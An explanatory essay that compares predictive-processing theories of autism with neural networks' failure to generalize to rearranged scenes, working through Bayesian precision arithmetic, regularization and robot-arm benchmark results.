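# Predictive-processing theories of autism and over-specific generalization in neural networks

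## The question and the concepts it needs

Predictive-processing theories of autism are hypotheses about how autistic people perceive and learn, based on the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its expectations when a prediction fails. Their proponents suggest that in autism, the brain gives unusually high weight to sensory detail relative to its expectations. The Transmitter's *The predictive coding theory of autism, explained*, an article for general readers, says that, as a result, the brain stays attuned to details and finds it harder to generalize. Artificial neural networks can fail in a way that sounds similar, mastering their training examples but breaking down when familiar objects appear in a new arrangement. Whether the similarity goes beyond these descriptions is an open question.

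LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. Researchers use it to test vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. LIBERO supplies 50 human demonstrations of each task, all in almost the same layout. Models trained on them succeed more than 90% of the time, as long as everything stays where it was. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects, and the arm kept reaching for the old spot. With two of the three models they tested, OpenVLA and π0, success dropped to zero soon after an object was more than 0.2 distance units from its usual place. The stronger π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. When the researchers removed the bottle altogether, the gripper still closed where the bottle used to be.

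A person would treat the second room as a variant of the first, with the same objects and the same job but one thing in a different place. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, a task consists of an instruction, a visual setting, a set of objects, the starting positions of those objects, and a test for success. Rearranging the scene changes only the starting positions. Treating it as a variant means keeping everything that does not depend on position and working out the rest again. If the bottle is now 20 cm further left, the hand should end up 20 cm further left and then grasp and lift as before.

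Whether two rooms count as variants depends on the task, so how similar they look cannot settle it. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) generated new robot demonstrations by moving LIBERO's objects at random. For an instruction such as "the bowl next to the plate", they allowed only small displacements, because a bowl on the far side of the table would no longer match the description.

They also explain the original failure. If an object always stands in one place during training, its identity and its place are tied together in the data, and nothing in training requires a learner to separate them. Human vision seems to start with some of that separation built in. Parr, Rees and Friston (2018), in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, interpret the brain's two visual processing streams, one for what an object is and one for where it is, as two independent beliefs, meaning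 that knowing what an object is does not tell you where it is.

### Generalization and inductive bias

Generalization means applying knowledge or skill learned from particular examples to new contexts. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that the mathematical theory of generalization mostly covers the easy case where new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A rearranged scene usually falls outside that distribution, where the theory offers no general guarantees.

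Over-specific generalization is learning that holds for the trained examples but does not extend to changed versions that should count as the same. Ilievski and colleagues use a similar term, undergeneralisation, for cases where a change in the input disturbs a model far more than it should. Their opposite term, overgeneralisation, is for cases where a model makes confident errors because it ignores a difference that matters. The same robot can show both problems. When Zhou and colleagues put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing belonged, the arm picked up the soup. Its learning was too specific about place and far too loose about identity, so any description of learning as "over-specific" needs to state which feature it is over-specific about.

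Nor is holding on to particulars a fault in itself. Nobody wants a system to generalize its way to the capital of France.

A learner can pick up the wrong rule when more than one rule fits its training data. After 50 demonstrations in one layout, "reach for the salad dressing" and "reach for this point on the table" fit the data equally well. The choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Mitchell argued that consistency alone will never be enough to choose.

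The bias in a neural network has many sources. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists several, including the optimization algorithm, the order of the training material, and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples). Some biases rule out certain solutions, while others only favor some solutions over others. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) calls it a "soft inductive bias" when a learner can represent almost anything but favors simpler solutions among those that fit the data, and argues that this preference explains much of deep learning's success.

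A simple rule is not necessarily the intended one, though. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that tells oranges from avocados by colour alone. This rule is simple, but it fails on a green orange. Likewise, a fixed point on the table may well be a simpler target than a bottle the robot has to find.

### Priors, precision and prediction error

In statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what a system expects before it sees the present evidence. For learning as a whole, the prior ranges over possible rules. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), every learning method has restrictive inductive biases, and a Bayesian analysis locates them in the prior.

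Priors also apply to single acts of perception. Parr and colleagues use the example of a lamp. Its position is hidden because the eye receives only a pattern of light, and the brain has to infer the position from that pattern. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of each position is its prior probability times the probability of the observed pattern if the lamp stood there, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next look.

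The recipe becomes simple arithmetic when both ingredients are Gaussian, that is, bell curves. Let the prior have mean m and the sensory reading have value x. Each has a variance, which measures its spread. The inverse of the variance is the precision, or how sharply the system trusts that source. Write P for the precision of the prior and S for the precision of the reading. Then:

estimate = (P × m + S × x) / (P + S)

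variance of the estimate = 1 / (P + S)

This follows from the multiplication. For a candidate position θ, the two bell curves have exponents −P(θ − m)²/2 and −S(θ − x)²/2. Multiplying the curves adds the exponents, the sum is again quadratic in θ, and completing the square yields a new bell curve with the mean and variance above. A rearranged version is often handier:

estimate = m + K × (x − m), where K = S / (P + S)

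The term x − m is the prediction error, the difference between what the system sensed and what it predicted. K is the fraction of that error that is added to the estimate.

Suppose someone expects the lamp to be at position 10 along a shelf, with variance 4, and a glance suggests it is at 16, also with variance 4. Both precisions are 1/4, so K is 1/2. The prediction error is 6, and the estimate moves by half of that, from 10 to 13. The variance of the new estimate is 1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2, less than the original 4, because two sources together locate the lamp more precisely than one.

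Haker, Schneebeli and Stephan (2016), in *Can Bayesian Theories of Autism Spectrum Disorder Help Improve Clinical Practice?*, describe the update more loosely, as proportional to the precision of the input divided by the precision of the prior belief. This ratio rises and falls with the weight but does not equal it. In the lamp example the ratio is 1, and a weight of 1 would mean ignoring the prior entirely.

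The arithmetic assumes that the lamp stayed put. A gap of 6 is about twice what the two variances would normally produce (the square root of 4 + 4, or 2.8), so somebody may have moved the lamp. If so, the old expectation deserves less weight. *Neural correlates of hierarchical predictive processes in autistic adults* describes a prediction error as either a reason to update or irrelevant noise. According to *Predicting emotional valence in autism*, the size of the update depends on how stable the environment seems. Volatility is how often the rules of an environment change, as distinct from random noise around fixed rules.

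Haker and colleagues connect this to generalization. A brain that revised its model after every surprise would overfit, building noise and accident into the model and making it brittle and of little use elsewhere. This is the main link between the theories of autism and the failures of networks, but it has a gap. Giving the senses a high weight should make a moved lamp easier to find, since with K near 1 the estimate lands close to 16. The robot arm instead went to the expected place despite the evidence from its cameras, as if K were near 0.

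One way to close the gap is to distinguish the prior over positions from the prior over rules. A learner with only a weak preference among rules may treat the bottle's exact position as part of the rule, and then strongly expect the bottle to be there. This is a conjecture about learning over many examples, and the lamp formula cannot establish it because it describes one estimate at one moment.

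### Autism

Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from behaviour and personal history. According to the CDC's copy of the criteria in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, a diagnosis requires lasting difficulties in social communication and interaction, plus at least two of four other features: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, very narrow and intense interests, and unusually strong or weak reactions to sensation. A person can therefore be diagnosed without any sensory differences, although around 90% of autistic adults report them, according to *Reduced Context Updating but Intact Visual Priors in Autism*, which also mentions strengths such as better performance in visual search. WHO's fact sheet *Autism* (2025) puts the prevalence at about 1 in 127 people and stresses that autistic people vary widely. Some live independently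 and others need lifelong care, and their intellectual functioning ranges from profound impairment to superior levels.

Difficulty carrying learning from one setting to another is not a diagnostic criterion for autism, but Haker and colleagues describe it in clinical terms. They write that some autistic people do not know how to behave in a situation that differs only subtly from a familiar one, and that a small variation in location or timing can make them feel uncertain. This seems similar to the moved bottle, but a person may recognize that a room is the same one with the chair moved and still dislike the change.

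The comparison with networks concerns mechanisms of learning and implies nothing about autistic people's values or worth. How a person weighs sensory detail has no bearing on what that person cares about. This needs stating because autistic people often face stigma and discrimination, as WHO reports, and because some of the interest in networks comes from goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

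### What the comparison could claim

Someone who says that autistic learning resembles network failure might mean that the behaviour looks alike, that the mechanism is the same, or that a remedy for one would help the other. Evidence for any one of these claims does little to support the other two.

For behaviour, researchers would have to show that autistic people and networks both do well in a trained arrangement and markedly worse in a changed one, on tasks that are fair to both. Such tasks are hard to design. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates what a system knows from what it manages to do under particular constraints. For example, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. A poor score in a rearranged room could likewise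 come from a blurry camera or a confusing instruction. A good match can also be weak evidence that two systems work alike. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features* reports that simple networks reproduced a complex pattern in human data despite being very unlike brains, perhaps because almost any system that learns the task will show that pattern.

Sameness of mechanism is a much stronger claim, and Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, show how easily a high score can mislead. They trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95%, against 88% for people. People are thought to follow the outline as a whole, but the score did not show that the network did the same. Its accuracy fell almost to chance on some images with a different line colour or width,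 whereas people who saw white lines in place of black ones still scored about 91%. A second network, which had access only to patches 33 pixels across, came close to 90% on the original task, so high accuracy did not require following the whole outline. The two networks failed on different variants, which suggests that they used different methods.

The same difficulty arises between the theories of autism. *An aberrant precision account of autism* points out that overrating the precision of the senses and underrating the precision of the prior are distinct mechanisms with the same effect on perception. In the formula, doubling S gives the same K as halving P.

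Showing that a remedy works requires testing it on the learners it is meant for. It doesn't require showing that those learners share a mechanism, since varied examples could help two learners for unrelated reasons. Such evidence exists for robots. Singh and Kanjilal trained a model on scattered layouts and also gave it an explicit list of object positions. After objects had swapped places, the model succeeded 51% to 94% of the time in three of four task groups, where no earlier model in their comparison exceeded 20%.

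For autistic learners, Haker and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite: a well-known environment, little random variation, many repetitions, and explicit definitions of abstract concepts. They base this on clinical experience and on established methods in behavioural therapy for autistic children, which is weaker support than a trial comparing varied with uniform teaching would be. The two recommendations need not conflict, because what helps someone acquire a skill may differ from what helps them use it elsewhere, but a result about robot arms is not enough to justify a teaching method for children.

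## What the predictive-processing theories of autism claim

Most predictive-processing theories of autism appeared from 2012 onwards, but they build on older observations. In 1983 Uta Frith and Maggie Snowling asked children to read aloud sentences containing words with two pronunciations, such as "tear". According to Brock's *Combining the old and the new* (2014), the autistic children pronounced the word the same way whether the sentence was about crying or ripping. In another early study, autistic children were better than others at finding a geometric shape hidden in a larger picture. Frith attributed both results to weak central coherence, a preference for local detail along with difficulty combining details into a meaning.

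In Laurent Mottron and colleagues' account, called enhanced perceptual functioning, autistic people process sensory detail unusually well, and their perception depends less on what they expect. Neither this account nor weak central coherence specifies the underlying computation. Brock complains that weak central coherence describes the kind of explanation researchers want without supplying one.

### Broad priors

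Pellicano and Burr (2012) propose the weak-prior account in *When the world becomes ‘too real’*. They suggest that autistic people have broader priors ("hypo-priors") than other people. A broad prior spreads its probability over many possibilities, so it does little to narrow down what a sensory signal could mean.

Pellicano and Burr illustrate their theory with a line drawing of a curved roof tile. Several shapes, seen from different angles, would produce the same lines. Most people see it as a half-pipe viewed from above, because their prior favours views from above and gentle curves. When Pellicano and Burr made that prior ten times broader, three different shapes became almost equally probable.

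Priors also smooth perception over time. When people judge a series of lengths, durations or weights, their answers drift towards the average of those they judged recently, which suggests that people can form a prior within a few minutes. A broader prior smooths less, so even a constant stimulus seems to vary. Pellicano and Burr think this could produce the sensory overload that many autistic people describe.

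Predictive-processing theories might also explain why, as Leo Kanner noted in his 1943 description of autism, a child who dreads loud noises may happily make equally loud ones. The reason may be that the child can predict their own noises. By the same reasoning, insistence on sameness comes more from trouble predicting change than from disliking it.

The boldest claim in their article is that autistic people see the world more accurately. Teufel, Subramaniam and Fletcher (2013), in *The role of priors in Bayesian models of perception*, call this "fundamentally misguided", because a prior that matches the world makes estimates more accurate. Either side can be right, depending on whether the prior matches the world, as the lamp on the shelf shows. Suppose the lamp's position varies around 10 with variance 4, and the error in a glance also has variance 4. An observer who knows this gives the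 glance a weight K of 0.5 and makes an average squared error of 2. An observer whose prior has variance 36 uses a weight of 0.9 and makes an average squared error of (0.1² × 4) + (0.9² × 4), or 3.28. But if somebody has moved the lamp to 16, the first observer's average squared error is 10 and the second's is 3.6.

A broad prior therefore helps in unusual situations and hurts in ordinary ones. Visual illusions are unusual situations where experience misleads, so someone who resists them doesn't necessarily see more accurately in general. Pellicano and Burr partly concede this. They write that priors reduce overall error, and they use "accuracy" to mean freedom from bias.

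### Sharper senses

Brock replied the same year that autistic people might have ordinary priors and less noise in their sensory input (reported in van Boxtel and Lu, 2013, *A predictive coding perspective on autism spectrum disorders*). The two proposals are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same estimates. K is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior and sensory variances. In the lamp example, widening the prior's variance from 4 to 36 makes K equal to 36/(36 + 4), or 0.9, and moves the estimate from 13 to 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 15.4. Leaving the prior alone and cutting the sensory variance to 0.44 makes K equal to 4/(4 + 0.44), which is also 0.9 and gives the same estimate.

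The broad prior and the sharper senses leave the observer with different amounts of uncertainty. The variance left after the glance equals K times the sensory variance, or 3.6 with the broad prior and 0.4 with the sharper senses. It was 2 before either change, so the broad prior lowers the observer's confidence and the sharper senses raise it. In *An aberrant precision account of autism*, Lawson, Rees and Friston suggest that experiments could use this difference to decide between the theories.

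To calculate the prior's variance from K, an experimenter also needs a separate measure of sensory noise. Randeniya and colleagues, in *Reduced Context Updating but Intact Visual Priors in Autism*, multiply the sensory variance by K/(1 − K). If K is 0.9, the prior variance is 36 when the sensory variance is 4, but about 4 when the sensory variance is 0.44.

Repeated answers can also help distinguish less sensory noise from a broad prior. If someone looks at the same lamp many times, the noise in each glance enters the estimate, multiplied by K. Van Boxtel and Lu point out that less sensory noise should make a person's answers more consistent, while a broad prior should make them less so. They cite a finding that autistic people's reaction times vary more than usual, which would favour broad priors. This is weak evidence, since a reaction time is not an estimate and depends on much besides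 perception. Pellicano and Burr answered Brock by citing signs of more neural noise in autism.

Having less noise also differs from believing that one has less. A brain could have ordinary senses, with a variance of 4, and treat them as if the variance were 0.44. Its estimates and its confidence would match those of a brain with sharper senses, but its answers would vary as much as with a broad prior. The lamp formula gives these figures, assuming that the lamp and the prior stay the same between glances:

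| | Estimate after a reading of 16 | Variance the observer believes remains | Variance of repeated estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (both variances 4) | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Broad prior (variance 36) | 15.4 | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| Sharper senses (variance 0.44) | 15.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Overtrusted senses (variance 4, believed to be 0.44) | 15.4 | 0.4 | 3.24 |

### Misjudged precision across a hierarchy

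Lawson, Rees and Friston base their theory on this kind of misjudgment. They use predictive coding, a proposal about how brain circuits carry out Bayesian inference. Higher brain areas send predictions to lower ones, which send back the errors. The brain holds expectations at many levels, from visual patterns to facial expressions, and at each level an expected precision sets how strongly the errors count. The brain has to estimate these precisions, much as a statistician estimates a standard error, and it can get them wrong.

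According to one predictive-processing theory, the brain in autism fails to give sensory errors less weight when the context makes them uninformative, which is called a failure of sensory attenuation. For example, the brain's response to a repeated face normally fades as the face becomes predictable. If the weight stays high, the response fades less, and the person remains constantly alert to sensation.

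In a hierarchical model, Pellicano and Burr's account implies that precision is too low at the higher levels, where the priors come from, while Brock's implies that it is too high at the sensory levels. Lawson, Rees and Friston lean towards the sensory explanation. They also warn that a problem at one level will affect the others during development. A child who grows up with overly strong sensory prediction errors will learn different high-level expectations, so an adult may show differences at both levels whichever came first.

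In their theory, precision corresponds to how responsive error-signaling cells are, which chemical messengers such as acetylcholine and dopamine can adjust. Many different biological causes could therefore lead to the same imbalance. This would suit a condition as varied as autism, but it also makes the theory less specific. Lawson, Rees and Friston described the evidence in 2014 as "circumstantial and suggestive".

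### High and inflexible precision

Van de Cruys, Evers and colleagues (2014), in *Precise Minds in Uncertain Worlds*, also think that sensory errors carry too much weight in autism, but they focus more on learning. Their theory, HIPPEA (high, inflexible precision of prediction errors in autism), and the theory of Lawson, Rees and Friston are the two main versions of the high-precision account.

Their article opens with Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who is disturbed that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 should have the same name as the same dog seen from the front at 3:15. The theory explains how a learner could come to perceive things as Funes does.

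It starts from the fact that prediction errors have two effects. An error immediately corrects the current estimate, as when a glance shifts the estimate for the lamp from 10 to 13. Over time, errors also change what the learner predicts. The weight given to an error therefore affects both what people perceive now and what they learn from it.

No two experiences are identical. A dog turns its head, the light changes, or a voice is a little higher than the last one, so some prediction error remains even after the learner has learned everything there is to learn. Van de Cruys and colleagues imagine an outcome that normally varies by 3 units either way. An error of 2 is no reason to change one's expectations. If the usual outcome has shifted for good, however, the errors are informative and the learner should update. The brain cannot directly observe whether an error reflects normal variation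 or a lasting change, so it has to learn which errors to learn from and give the rest less weight.

If the weight on prediction errors stays high whatever happens, the learner overfits, as Haker and colleagues warned, and treats each new example as an exception to the earlier ones. Predictions based on these exceptions rarely fit the next example, which causes more errors and so more exceptions. The learner never forms a general category such as "dog", because that requires ignoring the differences between dogs.

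A learner who expects too little variation could reject most members of a category. Suppose dogs vary in some feature with a standard deviation of 3, and a learner accepts an animal as a dog if the feature is within two expected standard deviations of the average. A learner who expects the true spread accepts about 95% of dogs. One who expects a standard deviation of 0.5 accepts only those within 1 unit of the average, about 26%, and needs other categories for the rest.

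To recognize a word whether a man or a woman says it, a child has to ignore the absolute pitch of the voice. Van de Cruys and colleagues note that some autistic people perceive pitch exceptionally well and also have language difficulties, and they suggest that overly specific sound categories could link the two.

They also discuss an experiment by Legare in which children learned that certain blocks, called blickets, made a box light up, and then saw one fail to do so. About half the children looked for a cause, such as missing batteries, while a third decided that the block wasn't really a blicket. Those who looked for a cause then tried new combinations and positions, while those who reclassified the block mostly sorted the blocks into two groups. None of the children were autistic, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

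Giving prediction errors a high weight would not by itself split categories. A learner that keeps a single running estimate and gives every new error a weight of 0.9 forgets earlier examples quickly, because the latest example makes up 90% of its estimate and the one before that 9%. To form many narrow categories, the learner must also store exceptions instead of overwriting them. Van de Cruys and colleagues credit autistic people with exact memory and a talent for rote learning, which would fit with storing exceptions. Still, a learner that forgets and a learner that stores exceptions fail to generalize for different reasons, and an experiment would need to distinguish them.

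In both this theory and Pellicano and Burr's, perception stays close to the sensory input in the moment, but the theories differ on what happens after learning. In Pellicano and Burr's, broad priors give a person vague predictions, whereas in this one, overly precise errors lead to exact predictions about each particular thing the person has met. In an earlier reply to Pellicano and Burr, *Weak priors versus overfitting of predictions in autism* (2013), Van de Cruys and colleagues called such exact predictions "strong, but overfitted, and non-generalizable".

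The robot arm also acted as if a bottle were at one exact spot, but someone who gives prediction errors a high weight should notice at once when the bottle is gone.

Van de Cruys and colleagues see their theory as compatible with both older accounts. Extra weight on low-level errors would bring out fine detail, as in enhanced perceptual functioning. Expectations tied to exact details would make people notice the overall pattern less automatically, as in weak central coherence. They add that autistic people can still see the whole when given more time or explicitly told to look for it.

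### Overestimated volatility

Van de Cruys and colleagues concluded in 2014 that if every error seems important, the world will seem to change all the time. Lawson, Mathys and Rees tested this idea in *Adults with autism overestimate the volatility of the sensory environment* (2017). In their experiment, a high or low tone was a clue to whether a house or a face would appear next, and what each tone predicted changed from time to time. Autistic adults were less surprised than others when the clue was wrong. According to the researchers' model, they learned faster about how changeable the environment was, and they tended to discount past information, as The Transmitter reported in *For people with autism, unforeseen events come as no surprise*.

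Reduced surprise makes sense if autistic people hold looser expectations because they think the rules may have changed, though it may seem to conflict with the other theories, which describe them as flooded with prediction errors. In information theory, the surprise of an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. If someone is 90% sure that a face will follow the tone, seeing a house instead carries 3.3 bits of surprise. If they suspect the rule has changed and are only 60% sure of a face, the house carries 1.3 bits.

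Overestimating volatility can also produce what looks like a broad prior. Suppose the lamp drifts between glances. Before each glance, the observer has to add the variance of the expected drift to the variance left over from the last glance. If both are 2, the prior has variance 4, as in the original example. If the observer instead expects a drift with variance 34, the prior has variance 36 and K rises to 0.9. The cause is then a mistaken belief about how much the world changes, and the observer could still remember accurately where the lamp was.

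Van de Cruys and colleagues think that overweighted errors make the world seem changeable, but believing that the world is changeable could equally cause errors to be overweighted. The basic finding is also uncertain, since *Predicting emotional valence in autism* found no robust difference between groups in a similar task that involved judging emotional faces. The same article summarizes a newer proposal by Shi and colleagues that autistic people combine priors with evidence in the usual way when making a single judgment, but revise their priors more from one trial to the next.

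### What each theory predicts

Weaker visual illusions would fit all of these theories, since each holds that expectations influence perception less in autistic people. *Disentangling “Bayesian brain” theories of autism spectrum disorder* (Schneebeli, Haker and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four candidate mechanisms: overprecise sensations, imprecise priors, inflexible priors and altered hierarchical learning. To choose among the theories, researchers need predictions that differ between them.

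- Broad priors should help when experience misleads, as in copying a drawing of an impossible object. They should hinder when experience settles an ambiguity, as in using a shadow to work out an object's shape. People should also feel less sure of what they perceive, and their answers should vary more.
- Less noisy senses should move estimates just as far towards the evidence, but with steadier answers and greater confidence.
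- Overtrusted senses should also raise confidence, without making answers steadier. Brain responses to repeated sights and sounds should fade less. When each eye sees a different picture, people should see a mixture of the two for longer, because the expectation that only one object can be in one place has less influence.
- High and inflexible precision should leave people good at exact associations and at rules that stay fixed, even if those rules are only usually right. People should also cope with a change of rule if someone announces it. The trouble should come when a rule changes without warning and the outcomes are noisy too, because the learner then has to tell a real change from an accident.
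- Overestimated volatility should make people update too much during stable periods, when others have learned to disregard the occasional exception. Their reactions to expected and unexpected events should also differ less.

Van de Cruys and colleagues use their theory to explain why autistic people often differ less from others in the laboratory than daily life would suggest. Laboratory tasks usually have clear instructions, many repetitions and little accidental variation, and the theory predicts that autistic people will do well under these conditions. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that many negative results would not count against the theory. Tasks that combine noise with unannounced changes are a fairer test.

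Brock suggests that a theory could also be right about some autistic people and wrong about others. His own research on spoken words gives a reason to take this seriously. Children's use of context to identify a word depended on their degree of language impairment, whether or not they had an autism diagnosis.

The theories also imply different things about what someone learns when one chair is moved in a familiar room. Pellicano and Burr suggest only that weak priors could limit generalization during learning, much as overfitting does. If Van de Cruys and colleagues are right, the moved chair could lead someone to treat the whole room as new. Someone who overestimates volatility might recognize the room but conclude from the moved chair that everything else they knew about it is out of date.

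## How weak priors and high precision translate into network training

Some writers on predictive processing go further than Pellicano and Burr and treat weak priors as a direct cause of overfitting. In machine learning, they point out, a prior regularizes a model by discouraging it from fitting the details of its training examples. If autistic perception relies on weaker priors, then an autistic brain is less regularized and overfits. This would explain both skill at noticing small differences and trouble with new cases. In one variant, only sensory areas overfit, because weak long-distance connections give higher areas too little data to build good models.

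The claim that priors regularize is correct, and the derivation shows which kind of prior it concerns.

### A prior on weights acts as a penalty

A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next, and training adjusts them. Suppose a designer expects each weight to be near zero, with a Gaussian prior of variance V, and expects the training targets to scatter around the network's outputs with variance N. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a set of weights after training is proportional to their prior probability times the probability of the data given those weights. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The most probable weights are then the ones that minimize:

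(sum of squared errors) / 2N + (sum of squared weights) / 2V

Multiplying by 2N doesn't change which weights win, and gives:

sum of squared errors + (N / V) × (sum of squared weights)

*All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) contains the same derivation. The added term is called weight decay because it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each training step. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) describes weight decay as a strong default in neural learning. The penalty depends on the prior. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) notes that a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, penalizes the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares.

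The strength of the penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. In the lamp example, both variances were originally 4, so the strength was 1. Raising the prior variance to 36 reduces it to 1/9, as does lowering the noise variance to about 0.44. Broader priors and more precise senses therefore both reduce the penalty.

Networks can also misjudge precision. *Gaussian Neural Networks* discusses variance heads, extra outputs that predict how widely the data will scatter around a network's answers. Training divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so if a network predicts a variance of 0.44 when the true value is 4, its errors count about nine times as much as they should, and the penalty on its weights has correspondingly less influence.

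A lighter penalty, like a weaker prior, causes overfitting when examples are few and noisy compared with the number of weights, but it makes little difference to anything the data determine clearly. For a single weight whose input is always 1, the best value after n examples is the average target multiplied by nV / (nV + N). With one example, this fraction is the K of the lamp formula. It rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the prior variance V rises from 4 to 36, so the weight follows an accidental error in that example much more closely. With 50 examples, the same change raises the fraction only from 0.98 to 0.998.

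One simulation that seems to support the argument tested something more extreme than a weak prior. In *A connectionist model of category learning by individuals with high-functioning autism*, Dovgopoly and Mercado (2013) varied the weight decay of a network that learned to sort visual patterns. According to *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2019), generalization suffered when the weight decay was negative, which encourages large weights. But broadening a Gaussian prior only brings N/V closer to zero and never makes it negative. The simulation shows what happens to a learner that prefers large weights, whereas a learner with a weak prior has hardly any preference.

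### When two cues always occur together

Rearranged scenes pose a different problem from noise, because more data from a single layout would not have shown the robot whether the object or its location mattered. A very small learner is enough to show how a prior resolves this ambiguity.

The learner has two cues: whether the object is the right one, and whether it stands in the usual place. Each cue is 1 if true and 0 if false. The learner multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results to get its response. In all 50 training examples both cues are 1 and the correct response is 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the examples perfectly.

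If both weights have the same prior variance, the penalty is lower when the two cues share the weight. It is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an even split and 1 for relying on one cue alone. Each cue therefore gets about half the weight, and moving the object halves the response.

Now suppose the prior variance is 9 for the object's weight and 1 for the location's weight. The penalty divides each squated weight by its own prior variance, so a large object weight adds less to the penalty than an equally large location weight. The best weight for each cue is its prior variance divided by the sum of both prior variances plus N/n, where N is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. With a noise variance of 1 and 50 examples, N/n is 0.02, and the weights are 9/10.02, or 0.90, for the object and 1/10.02, or 0.10, for the location. Moving the object now reduces the response by only a tenth.

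| Prior variances (object, location) | Response in the trained layout | Right object in a new place | Wrong object in the usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 900 and 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 1 and 9 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Making both priors a hundred times broader changes almost nothing. Making both a hundred times narrower weakens every response, but the object still gets nine times the weight of the location. The learner's choice in the rearranged scene depends on which cue the prior favours. In the last row, where the prior favours location, the learner behaves much like the robot arm that ignored the moved salad dressing and picked up the soup now in its old place.

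A learner whose priors are all weaker by the same factor should handle a moved object about as well as before. This is a serious problem for the claim that weak priors explain poor transfer. Predicting worse transfer would require the further assumption that autistic learners favour different features, which weak priors alone don't imply.

The form of the prior matters too. With equal Laplace priors, every split of the weight gets the same penalty, since 0.5 + 0.5 and 1 + 0 both equal 1. If a Laplace prior favours the object even slightly, nearly all the weight goes to the object, and moving the object makes almost no difference.

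Stronger sensory signals could change the split in one way, by making one cue's signal larger relative to the other's. Tripling the size of a cue's signal has the same effect as multiplying the prior variance of its weight by nine, because a larger signal needs a smaller weight to produce the same response. A brain that registered exact position unusually strongly, compared with identity, would come to rely on position. This is a conjecture, and it also implies that a brain that registered identity unusually strongly would cope better than average with a moved object.

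### Noise as a regularizer

Adding random noise to a network's inputs during training can also make it generalize better. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this favours networks whose outputs change gently around the training examples, because noise adds more error when outputs change steeply. For example, if an output changes by 3 for each unit of change in an input, input noise with a variance of 0.04 adds 3² × 0.04 = 0.36 to the average squared error. If the output changed by only 1 per unit, the same noise would add 0.04.

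The full calculation also includes a term for the curvature of the output. Bishop showed that, to the accuracy of the approximation, this term drops out at the best solution because the network's errors average to zero there. So if the noise is small, training with it is equivalent to training without it and adding a penalty of the noise variance times the squared slope of the output.

In the two-cue learner, the slopes are the weights, so input noise works like weight decay. Equal noise on both cues does not change an even split between them, while noise on the location cue alone penalizes only the location's weight. If both priors have a variance of 1, location noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 shifts the weights to about 0.88 for the object and 0.10 for the location, close to what prior variances of 9 and 1 produced. Noise has to be applied to position to help with moved objects,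 as it was when Singh and Kanjilal scattered the robot's objects at random.

### The low-noise account of autism

Davis and Plaisted-Grant (2015), in *Low endogenous neural noise in autism*, propose that autistic brains have too little neural noise, the random fluctuations in neurons' activity that help other people generalize. Less noise should make faint or similar things easier to tell apart. But according to the University of Cambridge's summary of the same title for general readers, noise makes objects and situations seem more alike, which leads the brain to apply what it learned about one to another. With less noise, a person might learn quickly about one object in one situation without automatically applying this to a slightly different one.

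The account builds on an older theory from Plaisted (2001), who argued in *Reduced Generalization in Autism* that autistic people have trouble recognizing similarities between things or situations. Her chapter opens with one of Kanner's cases, a boy who always restored three pieces on a bookshelf to their old arrangement after someone had changed it. He clearly noticed the change and may have disliked it, but the case is poor evidence that he failed to see the similarity, because he had to recognize the same pieces on the same shelf to restore their arrangement.

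Bishop's result gives the low-noise account a possible mechanism. Less noise in a learner's inputs does less to smooth its responses, so they can change sharply between similar cases. This would explain trouble with small, continuous changes, such as a slightly different pitch or shade. It wouldn't explain why a learner relies on location instead of identity, because a learner that relies equally on both cues would still do so if the noise on each were reduced equally.

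Laurent Mottron raised a similar limit in a reply to Davis and Plaisted-Grant. The reply's abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *The costs of generality*. Mottron understood the theory to apply to features that vary continuously, such as pitch and brightness, and pointed out that autistic people are also unusually good at detecting patterns, which works more like crossing a threshold. He welcomed the idea that accuracy and rigidity go together. His main objection was that laboratory experiments had given little support to reduced generalization, even though autistic people's behaviour in everyday settings seems to show it. In the *Perceptual similarity in autism* experiment, for example, autistic adults took longer to learn a category, but the generalization test did not show the greater accuracy that the reduced-similarity theory had predicted for them.

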